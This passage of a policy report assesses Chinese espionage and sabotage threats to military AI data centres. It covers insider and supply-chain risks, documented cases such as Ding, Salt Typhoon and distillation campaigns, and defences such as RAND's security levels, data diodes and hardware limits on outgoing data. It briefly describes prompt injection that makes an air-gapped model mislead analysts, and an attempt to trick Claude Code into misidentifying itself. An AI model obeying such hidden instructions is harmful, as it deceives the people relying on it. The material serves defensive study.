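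Some threats are not limited to one zone. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as potential insiders, since an agent may have wide access and act without supervision. When companies train one model across several sites, attackers may intercept data travelling between those sites. Attackers also exploit newly published security flaws much sooner than they used to. The draft gives the fall in the average delay since 2018 as "more than 1,000" without a unit, but presumably this means days.

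### Staff, suppliers and neighbours

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, apart from brief passages on insiders and supply chains. They leave the building, its power and cooling, its suppliers and its staff to a separate project, though these may be the easier routes for a spy.

**Staff and contractors.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who repeatedly named human intelligence as their highest-priority threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting a spy hired, as well as coaxing information out of employees who don't realise what they are giving away. Harris and Harris emphasise the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies and the pressure Beijing can put on people with relatives in China. That pressure is a real risk, but spies can also bribe or blackmail people of any nationality.

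No US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet physical security rules meant to deter insider threats, and classified sites use staff with security clearances. Requirements are weakest at commercial sites that armed forces depend on indirectly, such as those where companies train models they later sell to the Pentagon.

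American companies buy printed circuit boards, optical transceivers (which send data through glass fibre) and liquid-cooling equipment from Chinese manufacturers. A part could contain a hidden device for spying or sabotage, or a supplier could stop delivering. Harris and Harris expect China to delay shipments of generators and transformers if it decides that its own AI projects need them more.

A tampered optical transceiver could in principle help a spy copy data, because data passes through it. A tampered power transformer would mainly be a means of sabotage, because it changes the voltage of electricity and handles no data. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* used customs records to find that an affiliate of xAI had imported 2,218 metric tons of Chinese transformers for Colossus, its data centre in Tennessee. xAI has a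 Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Asked about the findings, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*. The records are good evidence that xAI depends on Chinese equipment, but they do not show that anybody tampered with it or that Colossus runs military work.

There is little public evidence of tampering with large transformers. In 2019 American authorities seized a Chinese transformer bound for a Colorado substation, but whatever they found remains classified. Reuters reported in 2025 that unexplained communication devices, including cellular radios, had been found in Chinese solar inverters and batteries. That makes hidden parts in other power equipment more plausible, but it does not show that any exist in data centre transformers.

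**Power, cooling and water.** A few suppliers make most of the controllers for electricity, cooling and fire suppression, and customers often know little about where the components come from. An attacker who shut down the cooling could force the chips to stop or even damage them. Attacking the local utility might be easier, since many data centres get their water from small municipal suppliers with few IT staff. American agencies believe that Chinese hackers have already broken into some power and water networks so that they can disrupt them later. Such attacks could stop the American military from using a model during a war over Taiwan, though they would not give China a copy of it.

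**Electromagnetic leakage.** Working electronics give off faint radio signals, heat and sound, and their power use varies. A nearby spy may be able to infer from these what the equipment is processing. Security specialists call this a side-channel attack, and call protecting equipment against such leaks TEMPEST. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and says outsiders have trouble checking because the designs are secret.

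A leak of this kind normally carries very little information. At an assumed thousand bits a second, the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 500 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, and could decrypt a copy of the weights that the spy had obtained another way. Harris and Harris still think it plausible that some states could extract weights directly under certain conditions. They saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from the power use of the machine running it. That is much less than recovering the weights of a large model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about side-channel attacks.

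**Shared buildings.** Many companies rent space in a data centre run by someone else, which is called colocation. Colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity, according to Shah and Feldman's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent racks next to an American one, and its technicians could plant a listening device nearby or swap a component during routine maintenance. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. Shah and Feldman give no example of a Chinese tenant doing this to an AI company. They are most worried about Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese firms compete for scarce space.

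The problem could also arise at Fort Bliss, where the Army would share a site with Carlyle's commercial customers. The risk depends on whether the military and commercial parts share staff, cooling or network equipment, and on who the other customers are.

### The Gladstone study

Much of the public alarm about cheap sabotage and Chinese parts goes back to a study by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI and security. They spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they joined a team of former special forces and intelligence staff on a visit to a data centre that housed AI computers for a large cloud company. They circulated the full study in the White House, then published a redacted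 version in April 2025.

Harris and Harris claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. One of the former soldiers estimated the cost after looking at the site. The site's head of security estimated the repair time, saying, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris removed the method and the target from the public version, but said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive forms of the attack. If the estimate is right, sabotage needs far less money than a class 4 operation, though it may still need people with unusual training.

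They also write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They worry about the management controllers that Guo and Tomlinson discuss, because one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the controllers' chips. They expect China to try to infiltrate ASPEED, but offer no public evidence that it has succeeded.

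Data centres do wait a long time for large electrical equipment, so a six-month repair is believable if the attack destroys the right component. But nobody without the full text can judge whether $30,000 would be enough for such an attack. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the visit covered one site. Harris and Harris state that back-door electronics are known to have been found in Chinese transformers, but they link only to a story from CBN, a Christian broadcaster. Oligarch Watch later quoted the statement in its article on xAI without adding evidence.

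The brothers also told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, about two incidents they had learned of. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on an unnamed component could have closed a site for months if it had succeeded. They named neither company. OpenAI, which the study criticises, said the claims about its own security seemed outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that American AI companies were badly outmatched by Chinese intelligence, which supports the study's general warning more than any of its particular claims.

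Gladstone earns money by advising on these dangers, and its founders argue for urgent action, so they have some interest in a frightening conclusion. They also took care to withhold details that might help an attacker. Officials with the full version can ask engineers to test the sabotage claim. For everyone else, the claim is a plausible warning from people with relevant contacts, and the price is best treated as one expert's rough guess.

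### What isolation closes

The Pentagon's most secret computers have no connection to the internet, which is called an air gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built, strictly partitioned sites for running AI in national security work. Isolation eliminates some of a spy's possible routes but barely affects others.

| Route | At an isolated classified site |
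|---|---|
| Breaking in over the internet | Closed, unless somebody carries malicious software inside |
| Distillation through outside accounts | Closed to outsiders, though a cleared user could try |
| Sending weights out over the internet | Closed |
| A hostile tenant next door | Closed if the government is the only occupant |
| A disloyal or careless employee | Open, but vetting and searches make it harder |
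| Tampered parts, firmware or software | Open |
| Electromagnetic leakage | Open unless the building has shielding and enough distance from outsiders |
| Attacks on power, water or cooling | Open |

Isolating a data centre from outside networks mainly stops weaker attackers. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 routes for stealing model weights, and cites Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a well-protected organisation that suffered a severe breach. An isolated site still needs software, spare parts and new models, and each delivery gives an attacker an opportunity.

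At an air-gapped site, tampered parts are a greater danger for sabotage than for theft. A spying implant has trouble sending data out, but one that only has to break something can wait for a certain date or condition.

Prompt injection can cross an air gap as well. Intelligence agencies collect foreign documents, and an adversary who expects a model to read them could hide instructions in the text. The model would have no outside connection through which to leak secrets, but the instructions might cause it to mislead the analyst.

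Isolating a military data centre does not protect the developer's own copy of a commercial model. A thief who stole that copy could get most of the model's general ability without going near a military base.

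## What the public record shows about Chinese espionage against AI

None of the best-known cases of Chinese spying involves model weights or classified data from a military AI data centre. The closest cases involve the designs of a commercial data centre, engineers in China who helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, and hackers in American telephone and power networks. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of American models, which requires no break-in.

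Some industry insiders think that states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, according to Mahmood (2026), *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Mahmood's only source for this is the Gladstone study by Harris and Harris. Outsiders cannot check the claim, or Harris and Harris's account of a theft from an unnamed company's AI data centre.

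The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND's experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a military victim has even more reason than a company to keep quiet. An intelligence service that stole a model would probably run it in secret, because if a Chinese company published the model, the American developer could recognise its own weights by comparing the numbers.

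At least one attempt to hack an AI developer is on record. A Chinese group sent OpenAI's staff personalised, deceptive emails. OpenAI disclosed the attempt in October 2024 and said its defences had stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes. Mahmood cites the attempt as proof that AI developers are already targets.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Courts have examined Linwei Ding's theft of AI secrets from Google more closely than any other such theft. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and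 by early 2023 he was setting up another company in China and acting as its chief executive. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its large models and answer users' questions. They covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. They also covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work on one job. Such software could be particularly useful in a country short of the best chips, which would have to coordinate a larger number of weaker ones to do the same work. The Justice Department lists no model weights or military data among the stolen secrets.

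On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

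To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They showed the jury that Ding applied for a state "talent plan" in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. He also cited Chinese AI policy in presentations to investors, and prosecutors said that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations with a supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria found this evidence insufficient. The ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

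The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes this as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China, but the law requires less. A thief can intend to benefit a government that has never heard of him. The Next Web notes that prosecutors usually prove such intent with messages, payments or a documented relationship. The talent plan application is good evidence that Ding wanted the state's support, but it doesn't show that any official asked for Google's files.

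Earlier accounts of the case need correcting in light of the ruling. In April, Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had set off the thefts. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict mentions no such encounter, although it would have been the most incriminating fact in the case. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) says that Ding was indicted for sharing the secrets with two Chinese companies. The announcement describes his ties to two companies and his plans for the technology, but does not mention him handing over the files.

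On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex (2026), *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). By comparison, an engineer who stole a California company's designs for detecting missile launches got 46 months (Justice Department, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). The missile-detection technology was for the American government's own use, while Google wanted some of its secret chip designs mainly as an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft.

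The US government still treats the case as a matter of national security. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese companies that had financed his project, according to *USA* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik. Sanctions do not require as much proof as a criminal conviction, so they add little to the evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

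The timing may be the most useful part of the case for anyone guarding a military AI data centre. Ding, an employee with ordinary access, kept removing files for about 11 months, and 19 months passed between the first upload and the last download. He needed no advanced hacking skills, and under RAND's classification an insider like him is only a class 3 threat.

### Engineers in China on Pentagon clouds

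In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain highly sensitive Pentagon computer systems. No theft is known to have resulted, but of the public cases, this one came closest to giving people in China access to a military data centre.

The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got round the rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised foreign engineers. An engineer in China would explain what needed doing, and the escort would do it on the Pentagon's system. But the escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, ProPublica found, which left little protection if an escort could not tell a repair from a back door.

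The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Uses Chinese Engineers to Maintain Pentagon Systems, Investigation Finds*. The Pentagon planned to run xAI's Grok models for its staff at Level 5. The engineers therefore worked on the same class of system that now runs military chatbots, though not on the classified networks at higher levels.

Mahmood points out that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to help with state intelligence work, and applies this to Chinese researchers in American laboratories. The argument is stronger for Microsoft's engineers, because they lived in China, where the police could enforce the law. ProPublica found that the arrangement left data vulnerable, but that does not show that any Chinese agency took advantage of it.

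Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon, and the plan mentioned neither the company's operations in China nor any foreign engineers. Microsoft may have told officials in some other way.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in August 2025 that the use of Chinese nationals on Pentagon clouds had ended. According to the Defense Department, he sent Microsoft a formal letter about a "breach of trust" and demanded an outside audit of the programme, including the code that Chinese engineers had submitted. He also ordered a separate investigation into whether anyone in the programme had harmed the Pentagon's cloud software. If either inquiry found a planted flaw, this would become the most serious case on record. A clean result would be less conclusive, because a good back door can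 look like an ordinary programming mistake.

In September 2025 the Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China and told them to record maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Engineers in other foreign countries can presumably still do some of this work, since companies must record it. Congress later passed a law on the subject that requires the Pentagon to brief it every year, apparently until 2029, based on ProPublica's description. The Pentagon launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, three months after the ban, so suppliers should never have used engineers in China to maintain it.

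### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two hacking groups that the American government links to the Chinese state. Neither is known for stealing AI, but both have broken into networks that the armed forces use or depend on.

In February 2024 CISA, the American cyber defence agency, published a warning with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies about the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has large American air and naval bases. It had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt essential services in a crisis. They thought its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

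The attribution is strong because several governments made it jointly, though they kept much of their evidence secret. China publicly denies involvement. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. The report is a second-hand account of an ambiguous remark, but it fits the choice of targets.

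A military AI data centre needs power, water and communications, so Volt Typhoon is the best public evidence that China might try to shut one down from outside, though it is not evidence that Chinese hackers can get at the data inside. A company that runs its own power plant and recycles its cooling water would be less exposed than the utilities that Volt Typhoon broke into.

Mahmood told Congress that Salt Typhoon got into major American broadband providers in 2024 to spy on politicians and the intelligence agencies. The hackers also reached the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which could have shown them whom the American government was watching.

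Salt Typhoon "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that NBC News reported in July 2025. The group collected administrators' passwords, diagrams of the network, and data passing between that network and its counterparts in every other state. The National Guard confirmed the intrusion but said it had not disrupted any missions.

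In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries linked this hacking to three Chinese technology companies, which they said supplied cyber services to China's intelligence agencies, including units of the PLA. The agencies listed military networks among the targets. The National Guard intrusion is therefore a documented theft from a military network, strongly attributed to China. The stolen diagrams and passwords could help hackers get into other military systems, but they would not give access to a classified AI site that shares no connections or passwords with the Guard's network.

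### Research funding and the Nvidia allegations

In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about covert Chinese funding of British AI research. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, had already briefed the heads of leading British universities in April 2024 on foreign states trying to obtain research with military uses.

Anyone who secretly pays for research can get much of what a spy wants without stealing anything. Funders usually see results before publication, have some say in what researchers study, and get to know the people doing the work. The damage is hard to measure because researchers may hand over the results willingly, deceived only about who is paying. University laboratories rarely hold the weights of frontier models or classified military data, so the most likely losses are methods and contacts. But some of these researchers may later work for a defence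 company or an AI developer, which would make the funder's contact with them more valuable.

DiMolfetta (November 2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that spying allegations concerning Nvidia had raised questions about how well military investigators help companies guard against foreign spies. The allegations are unproven.

### How distillation works

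Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions. The company needs access to the model, but American AI developers do not offer their services in China. Mahmood describes Chinese developers opening fraudulent accounts. American agencies also describe a grey market of middlemen, known as "transfer stations", who forward requests and hide their origin.

The company then sends very large numbers of questions on whatever it wants its own model to learn, such as fixing faults in software. It saves the answers, along with the model's written reasoning if it can get it. The reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to get from a question to an answer. Next, the company throws out wrong or badly written answers. OpenAI says some Chinese developers also use its models for this step, to grade answers in place of human reviewers.

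Finally, the company trains its own model, called the student, on the questions and answers that are left. For each question, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −ln P(the American model's answer | the question)

where P is the probability that the student would have given that answer. The computer works through the answer one token at a time. If the student gave the next token a probability of 10 per cent, the loss for that token is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 60 per cent, the loss falls to 0.5. After millions of such adjustments, the student tends to answer new questions in a similar way too.

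The American model's weights never leave its developer's computers, and the student model may have a completely different design. The company gets what any customer would get, but in much larger quantities. It may break the developer's terms of use, and opening accounts under false names may be fraud, but it does not have to enter a protected system. Nasz Dziennik noted that the law is less clear here than on ordinary theft of trade secrets.

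AI developers also use distillation legitimately, routinely training small, cheap models on the answers of their own large ones. A customer who sends a million questions may simply have a large business, so developers have to infer what customers are doing from their patterns of use.

Distillation is a limited way to spy on a military. It copies how a model behaves, so it reveals secret data only if the model's answers contain some. Outsiders also cannot send questions to a model on a classified network. But they can distil the public version of a commercial model that the Pentagon uses, and so learn something about the strengths and weaknesses of the military version.

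### The advisory of September 2026

The White House made its main accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling American frontier models in deliberate, "industrial-scale" campaigns. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander".

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

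| Company | When | American models it used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The companies mostly wanted reasoning, programming and the ability to work as an agent. Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that led some commentators to declare China had caught up. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

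The agencies wrote that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as intelligence analysts do, they put the chance at 55 to 80 per cent. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction, because a government may know that its companies are breaking a foreign company's terms of use and see no reason to stop them.

Some of the detail is wrong or poorly explained. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period. DeepSeek later updated both its models, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but then the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1,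 which made the company famous. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

These mistakes do not undermine the main accusation, because American AI developers had made it separately. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on them, but it is also best placed to measure its own traffic. The agencies may have relied partly on the same company records, so their advisory and Anthropic's count may not be fully independent.

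Besides the Chinese denials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The three agencies also call the technique legitimate and useful in AI research. The dispute is about access, because the American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, though the web pages in its training data contained many of them.

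This explanation weakens one popular argument against the company. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's V3 often calling itself ChatGPT as a sign of large-scale distillation. But by the time DeepSeek trained V3, the internet was full of text written by ChatGPT, so the model could have picked up the habit from that text even if nobody at DeepSeek had queried ChatGPT.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

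The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development of AI models. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Mahmood, who is very critical of China, concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

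The number of exchanges does not settle the argument. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would total 16 billion tokens at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. But a model learns most of its general knowledge from ordinary text and can pick up particular skills from far fewer examples. DeepSeek turned several small models from Alibaba and Meta into capable reasoners with about 800,000 examples that it had produced with R1. Sixteen million good examples, twenty times as many, could therefore make a real difference, especially in programming.

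Distillation can also save a lot of money. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good American model in 2025, 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000. The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line because the figure had convinced investors that a frontier model could be cheap. But DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the misunderstanding came from people who quoted the figure without that explanation.

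Mahmood mainly argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones with suspicious regularity, as they would if each one learned from the latest American release through distillation. But the lag has not been very regular, since Epoch AI's estimates range from 4 to 14 months. A follower can also keep pace by reading published research, hiring experienced staff and seeing which ideas have worked for others. These methods would produce much the same pattern as distillation, so the pattern is weak evidence for any one of them.

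Kratsios also claimed in April that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. This is hard to reconcile with the September advisory's claim that distillation greatly shortens Chinese companies' development times. Both claims could be partly right if distilled models do well on tasks similar to those they were distilled on but worse on unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker score on CAISI's private programming test fits this explanation but could have other causes.

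Distillation is of little use to a company unless it already has a good model of its own, enough chips to train it, and engineers who know which answers to keep. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work on reasoning and programming, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is the main source of their progress.

The PLA can benefit without doing any spying itself, because its units can download the open-weight models that several of the six companies publish.

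### Which cases matter most to military data centres

The ranking below starts with the cases that came closest to a military AI data centre, whether or not anyone stole anything. It leaves out the Nvidia allegations because they are unproven.

| Rank | Case | Connection with military data centres | Known loss | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft's engineers | Helped maintain Pentagon clouds at Levels 4 and 5 | None publicly known | None shown, but the engineers were within reach of Chinese law |
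| 2 | Salt Typhoon | Broke into a National Guard network | Passwords, network diagrams, data traffic | Strong |
| 3 | Volt Typhoon | Broke into the kinds of utilities that data centres need | Hidden access that could allow disruption | Strong |
| 4 | Linwei Ding | Took designs for commercial AI supercomputers | More than 2,000 pages | Not proved in court |
| 5 | Distillation | Copied abilities of commercial models, some of which the Pentagon also uses | Billions of tokens of answers | Government "likely" aware |
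| 6 | Funding of British research | Could provide methods and contacts | Hard to measure | Alleged by MI5 |

If proven harm counted for more than closeness, Salt Typhoon would come first and Microsoft's engineers last. For AI technology alone, the Ding and distillation cases would lead, because they are the only ones here in which someone demonstrably took something that helps to build or run large models.

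## How AI data centres can be protected against state spies

In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND matched its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should usually stop attackers up to class 3. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
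| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor logins, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computing on the chips |
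| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest states know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in four would get through two layers and one in 256 would get through eight. In practice, layers often share a supplier, an administrator or a login system, so a single failure can defeat several at once. Strength in one area also can't make up for weakness in another, so a developer that guards its main store of weights perfectly can still lose them from a forgotten copy on a test server.

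RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the best state operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Standards built on the levels

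RAND meant its levels as a rough guide, but an operator needs more precise instructions. It has since developed an SL3 standard, which its researcher Jair Aguirre presented at a workshop in July 2026, according to the programme published by NIST (2026). The text of the standard does not seem to have been published. In its later study of training methods, RAND defined five parallel levels for protecting ideas, which are harder to contain than weights.

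The most detailed public proposal for the top level, SL5, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the proposal, written as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The task force's June update has 43 controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

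The draft is for companies whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, but most of it would also suit a military site. A military site would have some advantages over a company. Its staff can hold government security clearances, whereas the task force had to design a private substitute for company staff. It may also be able to buy some chips through Trusted Foundry, a Pentagon programme of vetted manufacturers that is closed to companies without government contracts.

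### What companies and governments have now

A 2026 analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. An earlier post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 to SL3. Even SL3 may overstate their security. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release, though this does not mean they could have copied the model's weights.

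Companies have little commercial reason to go much further. Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 study, points out that a foreign state might plant a back door for use in wartime without hurting the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of Google DeepMind, which planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

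No government appears to have published a security level for its own sites. RAND's SL5 calls for the same protection as the most restricted American intelligence, so a government-owned classified site already has many of the necessary walls, guards and vetted staff. However, Thiergart and colleagues treat the Pentagon's rules for Secret information in the cloud (Impact Level 6) as a starting point. Classified sites also use commercial AI chips, which have weaknesses, and IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently break into even high-security government systems. An isolated classified site is therefore probably well ahead of a commercial one, but unlikely to reach SL5. An unclassified service with very many users, such as GenAI.mil, must be further from it.

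### Isolation and data diodes

Under the SL5 draft, the site's network has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller networks called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. An enclave must fit in one building and may run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can try out new code in the wider isolated network but not in an enclave, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's computer still has to cross another boundary to reach the weights.

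If an organisation connects isolated sites in different cities, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. But Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that any long-distance link can be safe against the strongest states, and they don't allow direct network links between enclaves.

A data diode lets data pass only in one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending light back. If the diode points inwards, staff can import documents and software updates without giving an intruder a way to send anything out. If it points outwards, the site can publish results without letting commands in.

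But a diode does not check what passes through it, so malicious software can enter through an inward diode and stolen weights can leave through an outward one. A site that answers questions from outside needs a path in each direction, so an intruder could in principle send commands through one diode and receive data through the other. Diodes are therefore most useful alongside strict checks on what crosses and a limit on how much.

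### The limit on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than most of the answers a model gives, so a site can allow answers out but make stealing the weights impractically slow. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

to leave. The last column of the table shows how much text the same connection could carry, assuming four bytes per token.

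| Limit | Time for one terabyte to leave | Text that could leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 310 tokens |

The limit has to be in the hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the theft or recognises the stolen data, which a thief can disguise as ordinary answers.

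The experts RAND interviewed strongly disagreed about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Each view makes sense for some sites. If each user receives an answer at 50 tokens a second, a limit of 10 kilobits a second serves about six people at once. That might be enough for a small intelligence team, but it would be far too low for a department-wide chatbot. A limit of 1 megabit a second would serve about 600, but a thief could extract the weights in three months, well within their useful life. A limit of about 50 kilobits a second would make the theft take five years and serve about 30 people at once. Operators can serve more users by compressing the text, or by keeping the model's written reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer, as Thiergart and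 colleagues suggest.

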